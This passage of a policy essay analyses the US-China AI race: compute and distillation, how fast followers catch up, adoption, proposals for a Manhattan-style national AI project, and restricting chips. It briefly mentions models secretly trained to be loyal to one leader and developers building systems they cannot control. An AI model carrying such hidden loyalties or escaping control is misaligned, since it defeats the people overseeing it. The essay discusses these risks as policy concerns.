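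R1 also seems to have needed much less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the training of V3, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards.

The $6 million or so that made headlines covers much less than the full cost of developing R1. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as people concluded that China had caught up. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments and R1's reasoning training. It is believable for the final V3 run alone. Spreading V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over those hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP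 per second for each chip, which is well within what DeepSeek's chips could do.

When DeepSeek released R1, it was also still behind OpenAI, which had announced o3 a month earlier. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3 and R1 scores 139.7. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models became useful for paid programming only with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 in mid-2026.

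### How much does distillation explain?

DeepSeek's R1 probably gained little of its reasoning ability through distillation from o1. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from users, and DeepSeek's first experiment produced long reasoning through reinforcement learning alone. V3 may have learned from text that OpenAI's models had written, since much of that text was on the web by then.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these, mostly about programming. In September, Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

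A developer can transfer a skill with far less material than the 100 billion tokens MiniMax may have obtained from Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. The size of the student model matters more than the amount of material. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics contest. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but not tenfold.

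The think tank IFP has tried to convert this into months, as ChinaTalk reports. It estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. The first conversion is reasonable. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it go 2.7 times as far, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage is then worth

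ln 16 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1.07 years,

or about 13 months. The 6.5 months are much less certain. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, where the student could see the teacher's complete reasoning. American companies now hide most of theirs, although their models' visible actions, such as editing files and running tests, are still useful for training programming models.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that such estimates give distillation too much credit. He accepts that text from a frontier model helps a new model start reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main source of Chinese progress or that losing it would slow that progress much. Epoch AI agrees at least that distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

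Events in late 2026 could help settle the disagreement. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99%. If distillation was shortening the Chinese lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a projection that it could reach nine months. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, so a longer lag would not show which restriction caused it.

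### Can a lead last if copying is fast?

Once one developer reaches a capability, others can soon match it with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth or less of the speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index, statistically indistinguishable from the 150 GPT-5 scored five months earlier. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

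A follower that always reaches the leader's level six months late never takes the lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure the gap. The backward-looking gap, the usual measure of lag, is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, the backward-looking gap is six months. But if the follower gains only 8 points a year, it will need a year to reach the leader's present score, and by then the leader will be 16 points ahead.

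In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably can't fully catch up by copying, though it doesn't rule this out. If both sides adopt the same improvement, the compute gap remains tenfold. Large companies and DeepSeek can read each other's papers equally easily, but the large companies have more compute for testing what they find. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy finished training methods.

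Developers may also have less to copy from each other. OpenAI disclosed far less about o1 than about GPT-3, and Alibaba has since shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. Some developers get better results than others from the same compute, which suggests that some know-how stays inside companies. But Mertens and colleagues doubt that this know-how can sustain a lead at the frontier, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

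### When a gap closes and when it grows

Whether followers catch up in the long run also depends on how one measures performance. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make this precise. Suppose two developers start with the same effective compute C₀. The leader's grows by a factor of b every year and the follower's by a smaller factor a. If P(C) is the performance that effective compute C produces, the gap after t years is

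P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap always shrinks towards zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the limit. A measure without a limit is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). This is because log C grows roughly as t log b for the leader and t log a for the follower, so the ratio between them settles at a constant. The gap in log(log C) is the logarithm of that ratio, so it settles at a constant above zero.

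A hypothetical example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the leader's and the follower's models both start with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step of a task. The leader's error rate halves every year and the follower's every two years. A model completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is its error rate, so the longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69/ε steps.

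| Year | Success on 10-step tasks, leader | Follower | Longest task at 50% success, leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 4 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 1,109 steps | 277 steps |
| 8 | 99.96% | 99.4% | about 17,700 steps | 1,109 steps |

People who need only ten-step tasks will soon hardly notice the difference between the two models, but those who want to hand over longer and longer projects will see the leader's advantage grow every year.

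Tests of real models show the same contrast. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a comparison in which seven Chinese and American models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site, but the cost ranged from about $4 for the cheapest models to $49 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Strong chess play became widely available long ago, and an ordinary phone can now beat the world champion. But Kimi K3 was still far behind on the long network attack.

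Epoch AI's index rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If American effective compute had been growing much faster than Chinese, the gap on the index should have widened steadily. It hasn't widened much, which suggests that the two grew at similar rates. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the two countries' overall compute also grew at similar rates. It thinks the gap in compute could widen in the near term, partly because of export controls and the huge data centres that American companies are building, and that the gap in capabilities could widen with it.

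The mathematics describes what happens in the long run, but not how long that takes. Even on a meek measure, where the follower eventually catches up, the gap widens before it closes. Secret improvements slow the follower but don't prevent it from catching up on such measures, as long as some progress is shared. In direct contests, a small advantage may be enough for the leader to keep winning even when both sides are close to the limit.

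### Does adoption matter more than being first?

People can gain from a technology without inventing it. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that automates office work, moved most of its work to a model from MiniMax and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. In the Bloomberg Businessweek report that El Financiero carried, Polsia's founder said that he would simply use Anthropic if cost were no problem. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. (OpenRouter is a skewed sample, since most people who use Claude get it elsewhere.)

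Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, bases his theory of national power on adoption in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which improve work in almost every industry, mainly benefit the country that uses them most widely. The more common view is that a country rises by dominating new industries and collecting the profits. In Ding's account, widespread adoption takes decades and depends more on training many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

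In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the advanced chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to American factories' wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the large number of mechanical engineers the country trained. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it did not because American companies used computers across more of the economy. He considers China better at producing new technology than at spreading its use. The historical evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few rivalries between countries that also differed in size, resources and much else.

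In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had reorganised buildings and work around electric motors, which took about forty years. Organisations also have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, being ten years ahead in using AI matters much more than having models that are six months ahead.

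In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many claims about China "catching up" rest on advantages that are not critical to frontier progress, and that people mistake ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as typical. Popular models and wide adoption can make a country richer without bringing it closer to the frontier.

The main objection to both Ding and the Princeton researchers is that earlier technologies could not do research or install themselves. If automated research greatly speeds up progress, one AI company could pull far ahead before the rest of the economy has reorganised. Some uses also need only one adopter. A government with a much better tool for breaking into computers could use it without waiting for factories and hospitals to change.

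Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first. But repairs help only once they reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

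## What could a concentrated national project achieve?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. Taken literally, the comparison would mean gathering the country's chips, datasets and researchers into one government effort. How much faster that effort could progress than companies do now depends on how much it helps to pool each of these inputs.

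### Forecasts and demands

Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race to superintelligence, quotes his main reason, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". By February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

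There were other calls for government control during 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders prepared a bill that would give the government half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading developers, along with voting shares and equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that President Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave to oligarchs. Even Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

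Most of these plans would change who owns the companies without pooling their resources. Under the Sanders bill, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be separate companies with their own chips and secrets, although a government with half the seats on both boards could push them to cooperate. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, expects governments to gain control gradually through shareholdings, large contracts and the allocation of compute, and thinks they have already started.

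### The Genesis Mission

The US government does have a large AI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research. Trump's November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets in one platform, train specialised scientific models on them, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. It also asked for a list of at least 20 problems to tackle, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

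In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects. Universities would lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only opened negotiations over each award, and the department could still withdraw. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. Others aim to find better ways of separating rare earth elements or to keep particle accelerators running smoothly. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). This announcement used "Super Intelligence" where July's had used "AI", but the work was of the same kind, such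 as a digital copy of a fusion device and a bigger database of RNA structures.

A project of this sort uses existing general models largely unchanged. The researchers get AI agents and advanced models through industry partners, so the government is mainly a customer of the companies that build frontier systems. The project succeeds if a reactor gets cheaper or an enzyme works. A race to AGI would try to improve the general models themselves, and would need most of the country's best chips. Genesis might help a little with that through its chip design projects, and scientific data could be useful for training. But it spreads money across hundreds of teams, whereas the Commission wanted to concentrate it.

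The Genesis Mission also has far less funding than the Manhattan Project had. The order set no budget, as Scientific American pointed out, and came after federal agencies had made deep cuts to research grants. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the research funding on offer at $293 million. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP in a year. The same share today would be $122 billion, roughly 400 times the Genesis research funding.

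### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

The original Manhattan Project itself combined different inputs, so the bomb is a poor example of a lone brilliant idea beating industrial effort. Only about 4% of the project's money went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. Most of the rest paid for huge plants that produced the explosive material. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so engineers built three kinds of plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and eventually passed the uranium through all of them in turn. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State provided a fourth route by making plutonium.

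But the people running the Manhattan Project knew what they were trying to do, as Joseph Martin and Marta Halina pointed out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (about 2019). Physicists had worked out the essentials of nuclear fission before the project began in 1942. The remaining work was mostly engineering: separating enough of the right uranium, making enough plutonium, and getting it to detonate. Nobody understood the principles of intelligence, so Martin and Halina thought a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment.

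That objection is somewhat weaker now. Scaling laws let a government fund a giant training run with some confidence that it will get a better predictor, but it can't tell in advance which abilities the model will have. Scaling laws also have no equivalent of critical mass, the point at which each fission sets off at least one more and the reaction sustains itself. The closest equivalent in AI is the proposed loop in which AI systems improve their own software. Enrico Fermi's team showed in December 1942 that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself, whereas economists have only estimates of whether the software loop would, and these fall on both sides of the threshold.

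The bomb project also had a clear end point, because the test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. Researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI or how to test for it, so a government could spend years in a race without knowing whether anyone had won. If capabilities arrive gradually, there may be no finish line, only a series of temporary leads. For this reason, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects a sprint and favors a marathon in which countries compete to put AI to use.

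The closest parallel between the bomb and AI is that both depend on a scarce input. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and few countries could enrich it. Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, so a government might hope to restrict them. But companies sell those chips by the million for ordinary business use. The compute needed for a fixed capability also keeps falling, whereas better bomb designs could stretch a supply of uranium only so far. The central estimate for language models up to 2023 is an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year, which compounds to more than 50-fold in four years. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. A country equally late in AI would need far less compute to build what the leader had built.

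Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (an Arabic translation of his Financial Times column, whose title means "AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), thinks the real difference between AI and the Manhattan Project lies in political economy. The bomb was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising and was funded first by technology companies' own cash and later by Wall Street. AI's leading figures are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, so many people see even their warnings about danger as attempts to protect their market. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to create an industry, whereas a government that wanted a similar project for AI would have to take over an existing one from its shareholders, lenders and customers.

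### Pooling compute

Researchers have worked out the benefit of pooling compute in more detail than that of pooling data or algorithms. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho considered a US government project that combined the private sector's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They estimated that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than would otherwise happen. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run they knew of.

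NASA's budget at the peak of Apollo was about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware. A dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second, and they expected this figure to improve by 30% a year. If the chips ran for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), the total would be

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

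The 0.4 is there because chips in a training run achieve only about 40% of their top speed, and the 2 because they work twice as fast with less precise numbers. A second method, which extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, and Berg and Ho put the resulting run at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. (With the efficiency assumptions in the formula above, 27 million H100s would manage about 1.8 × 10²⁹, closer to the headline figure.)

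They thought electricity would not be a serious obstacle. They estimated that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. But they seem to have assumed that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws 40% of its full power, when in practice it draws a good deal more. At full power the chips would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity, so the project might have to split the run across several sites.

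The two-year figure also depends on how fast training runs would grow without a project. The earlier Epoch AI report that Berg and Ho used for comparison has them growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase from Grok 3, released in early 2025, would take about four and a half years, until mid-2029. At the fivefold rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would take just under four years, and the project's advantage would shrink to about one year.

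Since then, private spending has reached the scale that once seemed to need a government.

| Programme | Spending |
|---|---|
| Apollo at its peak, as a share of today's economy | $244 billion a year |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, on the same basis | $122 billion a year |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, at the rate of late 2026 | about $40 billion a year |
| Genesis Mission research funding on offer in July 2026 | $293 million in total |

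Three companies spending as much as Anthropic would match the Manhattan Project at its peak. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, and it rents much of its capacity from cloud companies with larger budgets. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that no AI project came near Manhattan-like sums, but the industry as a whole now does. Berg and Ho had expected this, noting that the $244 billion a year in their estimate was roughly what American customers would spend on AI hardware anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing. Companies would therefore have spent most of that money without a national project.

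A government could merge the companies' compute. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much as it has now, or about a year of growth. This is more realistic for a project that began now, since it has missed most of the three years of purchases and would have to use chips that others have already bought. Merging also leaves the same share of chips for other work, whereas the 2 × 10²⁹ run would occupy nearly every AI chip in the United States for 100 days, including those that test new ideas and those that serve the customers whose payments buy more chips.

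A 4.5-fold increase in compute should raise a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 10 points, if the relationship economists found between effective compute and the index still holds. The best models gain 10 points in about eight months. American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so pooling the country's compute might double the lead if China did nothing in response. The government couldn't repeat this gain, however, because all the country's compute would already be pooled.

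Money can't shorten every step either. A company normally tests its methods on progressively larger training runs before it risks a very large one, and each test takes time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected, partly for this reason. Berg and Ho also left out what would happen to prices if the government suddenly wanted every chip on the market, or to supply if a war over Taiwan cut off the factories that make most of them.

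### Pooling data, secrets and people

Merging the companies' data would help less than merging their chips, because the companies already collect much of the same web text and buy from some of the same vendors. Their private data is more valuable: tasks written by paid experts, environments for reinforcement learning, and records of how people use the products. A government could also add datasets that no company has. The US government holds what the Genesis Mission's executive order calls the world's largest collection of scientific data, and adding it is the part of the mission that makes the most sense for training general models too.

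A merged team should gain something from combining the companies' secret methods. It could also avoid repeating experiments that one of the companies already knows have failed. But the gains from different methods overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their ablations. If two companies are each twice as efficient as outsiders, merging them would probably not make them four times as efficient, especially since staff who changed jobs have already brought some of the same ideas to both.

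A merged project could also run larger experiments, and so recognise methods that work well only at scale. Rivals that each test the same idea at a tenth of the scale might miss them. This advantage is smaller when each rival can already run large tests, as the leading American companies can.

On the other side is the loss of separate attempts. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of finding an important new method in a given year. If four companies work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

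1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 59%.

A single project with all the companies' resources would have to be almost three times as likely to succeed as any one company to match their combined chance of success. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, describes markets as a process of discovery. He argues that if officials choose which technical solutions to support, the country will never find out what the others would have done.

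The 59% figure assumes that the companies try different approaches. If they all try the same one, as Sutskever complains they do, the chance of success stays at 20%. A single project can also pursue several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it funded three kinds of enrichment plant as well as reactors. Centralisation therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, but one leadership decides how much variety to fund, and leaders in a hurry may prefer the method that already works.

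People are the hardest input to pool. In the 1930s many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States, and the war gave them and their American colleagues a reason to accept secrecy and military discipline. Martin and Halina doubt that any government could bring so much talent together today, when top researchers work for rival companies and respond to commercial incentives. Some would refuse to join a secret programme that resembled a weapons project, and requiring security clearances would probably exclude many foreign researchers. A national project that took over a company's chips might therefore lose part of the company's staff within months.

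### Security and room for caution

The best arguments for a single project concern security and reduced competition more than speed. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if the United States and its allies had only one developer. Government agencies could protect it with their strongest defences, and thieves would have fewer security systems to search for weaknesses. Companies would no longer have to release a model early for fear that a domestic competitor would do so first.

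Security matters even more when one enormous training run produces a file that a spy can copy. If a project gained a year's lead and a spy then stole its parameters, the rival country would also have a model that had cost a great deal of money to train. Yet Forethought doesn't see why the government couldn't provide or require the same protection for several companies as for a single project. A very large project would also give spies more employees and buildings to target, and more reason to try. The Soviet Union obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project despite extraordinary precautions.

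A longer lead could give the project more time for caution. If pooling extended the American lead from about seven months to fifteen, the project could use several of those months to test whether it could control a dangerous new system. Forethought concludes, paradoxically, that faster American development might reduce the pressure to race. But the extra months help only if the project's leaders are willing to pause, which might be politically harder for them than for a company because the project's purpose would be to beat China.

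Having fewer developers could also mean fewer dangerous mistakes. More independent attempts raise the chance of an accident as well as the chance of a discovery. If each of four developers ran an independent 5% risk of building a system it couldn't control, the chance of at least one failure would be about 19%. A single project would run a 5% risk if it was as careful as each company had been. But it might be less careful, because competitors examine one another's systems, publish safety research partly to look responsible, and have some reason to sell products that customers trust. Forethought thinks regulation could limit the worst effects of competition between Western companies, in which case merging them would improve safety less.

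### How rivals might respond

The calculation so far leaves out China's response. Forethought expects China to speed up, perhaps by merging its own developers, and to put more effort into stealing American models. If China merged its developers quickly, the American lead might stay the same or even shrink. China might also try to slow the United States, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which would cut the supply of the chips the project was meant to pool. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

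Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the assumptions behind a race are reasons not to start one. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, because it could make their nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. They would have reason to attack its data centres before it was finished. Rivals would keep pace with the project if their spies could get into it, and would have a stronger motive to use force if they couldn't.

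They see only three ways to avoid this. Rivals might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but power plants and chip orders on that scale are hard to hide. Or China might leave the American project alone because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, but then the race would be very close, with no time for safety.

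The danger depends on whether the advantage would arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improves gradually, its methods will spread across borders and other countries will keep rough military parity, much as they did with earlier industrial technologies. Recent evidence mostly fits the gradual case, since gaps between developers have lasted months. A national project would then bring a smaller prize than its supporters expect and less danger of an attack. If automated research becomes self-sustaining, however, a small lead could grow quickly, which strengthens the arguments both for racing and for fearing the race.

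The historical evidence on whether states attack rival programmes is mixed. In 1943 Allied commandos and bombers struck a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which they feared Germany would use in its nuclear programme. But the United States didn't attack the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949, although it had a monopoly on the bomb and knew that Stalin wanted one. An attack on American soil would be far more dangerous for the attacker, so cyber sabotage seems more likely than a missile strike. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such sabotage could be stabilising. Under the regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each great power knows that if it tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, others will disable its project. A single giant project would be the most obvious target under that regime.

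Katzke and Futerman think governments could agree to hold back, and they use a simple game to explain why. If both countries refrain from building superintelligence, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other country refrains. Refraining is then worth 10q on average, while racing is worth

2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q,

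so a country should refrain if q is greater than one ninth, or about 11%. Racing makes sense only for a country that is almost sure the other will race. A treaty with good inspections could raise q well above that level.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone, which reflects the belief that even the winner would face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50% confident in the other's restraint before holding back made sense. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. So people who accept the same logic may still disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad victory would be.

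Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government races despite the danger. It believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it, with equally disastrous results, if it doesn't. Given those beliefs, it is rational for a state that cares only about its own survival to go ahead, so an agreement would have to lower the chance that China builds it.

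### Who would control the project

A project strong enough to dominate other countries could also dominate its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would make a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it, whether they are in a company or in the security services. The danger is greater if they develop it quickly and in secret, since Congress and the courts would have little chance to set limits.

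Supporters of nationalisation have a similar worry but reach the opposite conclusion, because a few executives already have a lot of power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares them with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The head of an AI company can likewise release a model that others may later use to harm millions of people. She sees the comparison as a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. A national project would move that responsibility to officials who answer to voters at least indirectly, but it might also concentrate it further.

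Forethought worries most that a single project would lack the checks that come with having several developers. With several developers, outside experts can expose a dangerous plan, and each company has to sell good models to keep up with the others. A single project would have no rival with the knowledge to notice that someone had, for example, trained its models to be secretly loyal to a particular leader. It could also keep its best systems to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker ones. The government could require the project to share models or accept independent oversight, but it could later cancel those rules more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors.

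Forethought guesses that centralisation would "probably" be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. Under one compromise, a central project would do only pretraining and safety tests, and several companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. Another would keep the companies separate but require a central body's approval before any of them trained a much more capable model.

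Forethought also disputes the claim that larger training runs will leave room for only one developer anyway. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, for instance, two companies could split the market and both cover their costs. Rising costs would then reduce the number of developers without forcing a monopoly.

### Keeping the options open

In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy for a country that doesn't know which of these forecasts is right. Anthropic's Jack Clark summarised it in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). Of the seven broad strategies RAND describes, the closest to a Manhattan Project is "Dominance", in which the United States leads and suppresses everyone else's development. Others include building superintelligence jointly with China, stopping its development worldwide, and leaving progress to markets.

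According to Clark, the choice depends on five uncertainties: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether people can live with it safely, whether countries can agree to restrain it, whether anyone can gain a decisive lead, and whether a government can suppress other programmes. Dominance makes sense only if a decisive lead is possible and the United States can keep it. Current evidence doesn't show that either condition holds. Pooling seems to gain a year or so of compute, and Chinese developers have repeatedly closed gaps of a few months.

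Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, think that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is a security risk because it can push countries into an all-out race. They would rather make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking it. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers had less reason to strike first because their nuclear forces could survive an attack. Dispersed data centres would fit this approach better than one large site.

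In its September strategy, RAND proposes that the government pay now for abilities that would be useful in most of these futures. As Clark describes it, the government would learn to assess what frontier systems and large stocks of compute can do at home and abroad, develop ways to verify an international agreement, prepare emergency plans and train more regulators. These preparations would be expensive, but they would make it quicker to start a national project if a decisive lead became possible, and easier to verify an agreement if countries decided against a race. Clark, whose company is a major participant in the race, compares the current American approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

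## Can a government hold rivals back by restricting one input?

A government can try to keep its rivals from getting an input they need, rather than building faster itself. It might do this to stay ahead at the frontier, to stop others from ever reaching a particular dangerous capability, or to slow every country, including its own, under an agreement. A restriction that serves one of these aims can fail at another, mainly because better software keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

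### Why chips are the easiest input to restrict

| Input | Who supplies it | How visible its use is | How easily people copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few factories | High for large training runs, which need big data centres | They can't, because each new chip has to come from a factory |
| Data | The public web and many competing vendors | Low | As easily as any file |
| Algorithms | A fairly small group of leading researchers | Low | Through a paper, a conversation or a new employee |
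| Trained models | A few developers, some of whom publish them | Low, because a few chips can run one | As easily as any file of about a terabyte |

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. He notes that a handful of suppliers control the memory and the lithography machines that chip factories depend on. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

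Governments have no comparable control over data or algorithms. Vendors sell training data to both American and Chinese developers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think that most or all leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical findings, although a particular new breakthrough may be worth keeping secret. A government would have to restrict people in order to restrict algorithms. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

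Regulators can also use compute to set legal thresholds. A developer can calculate a run's compute before it starts, with C ≈ 6ND, but can test the model's abilities only after some of the training is done. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

### American controls on chips for China

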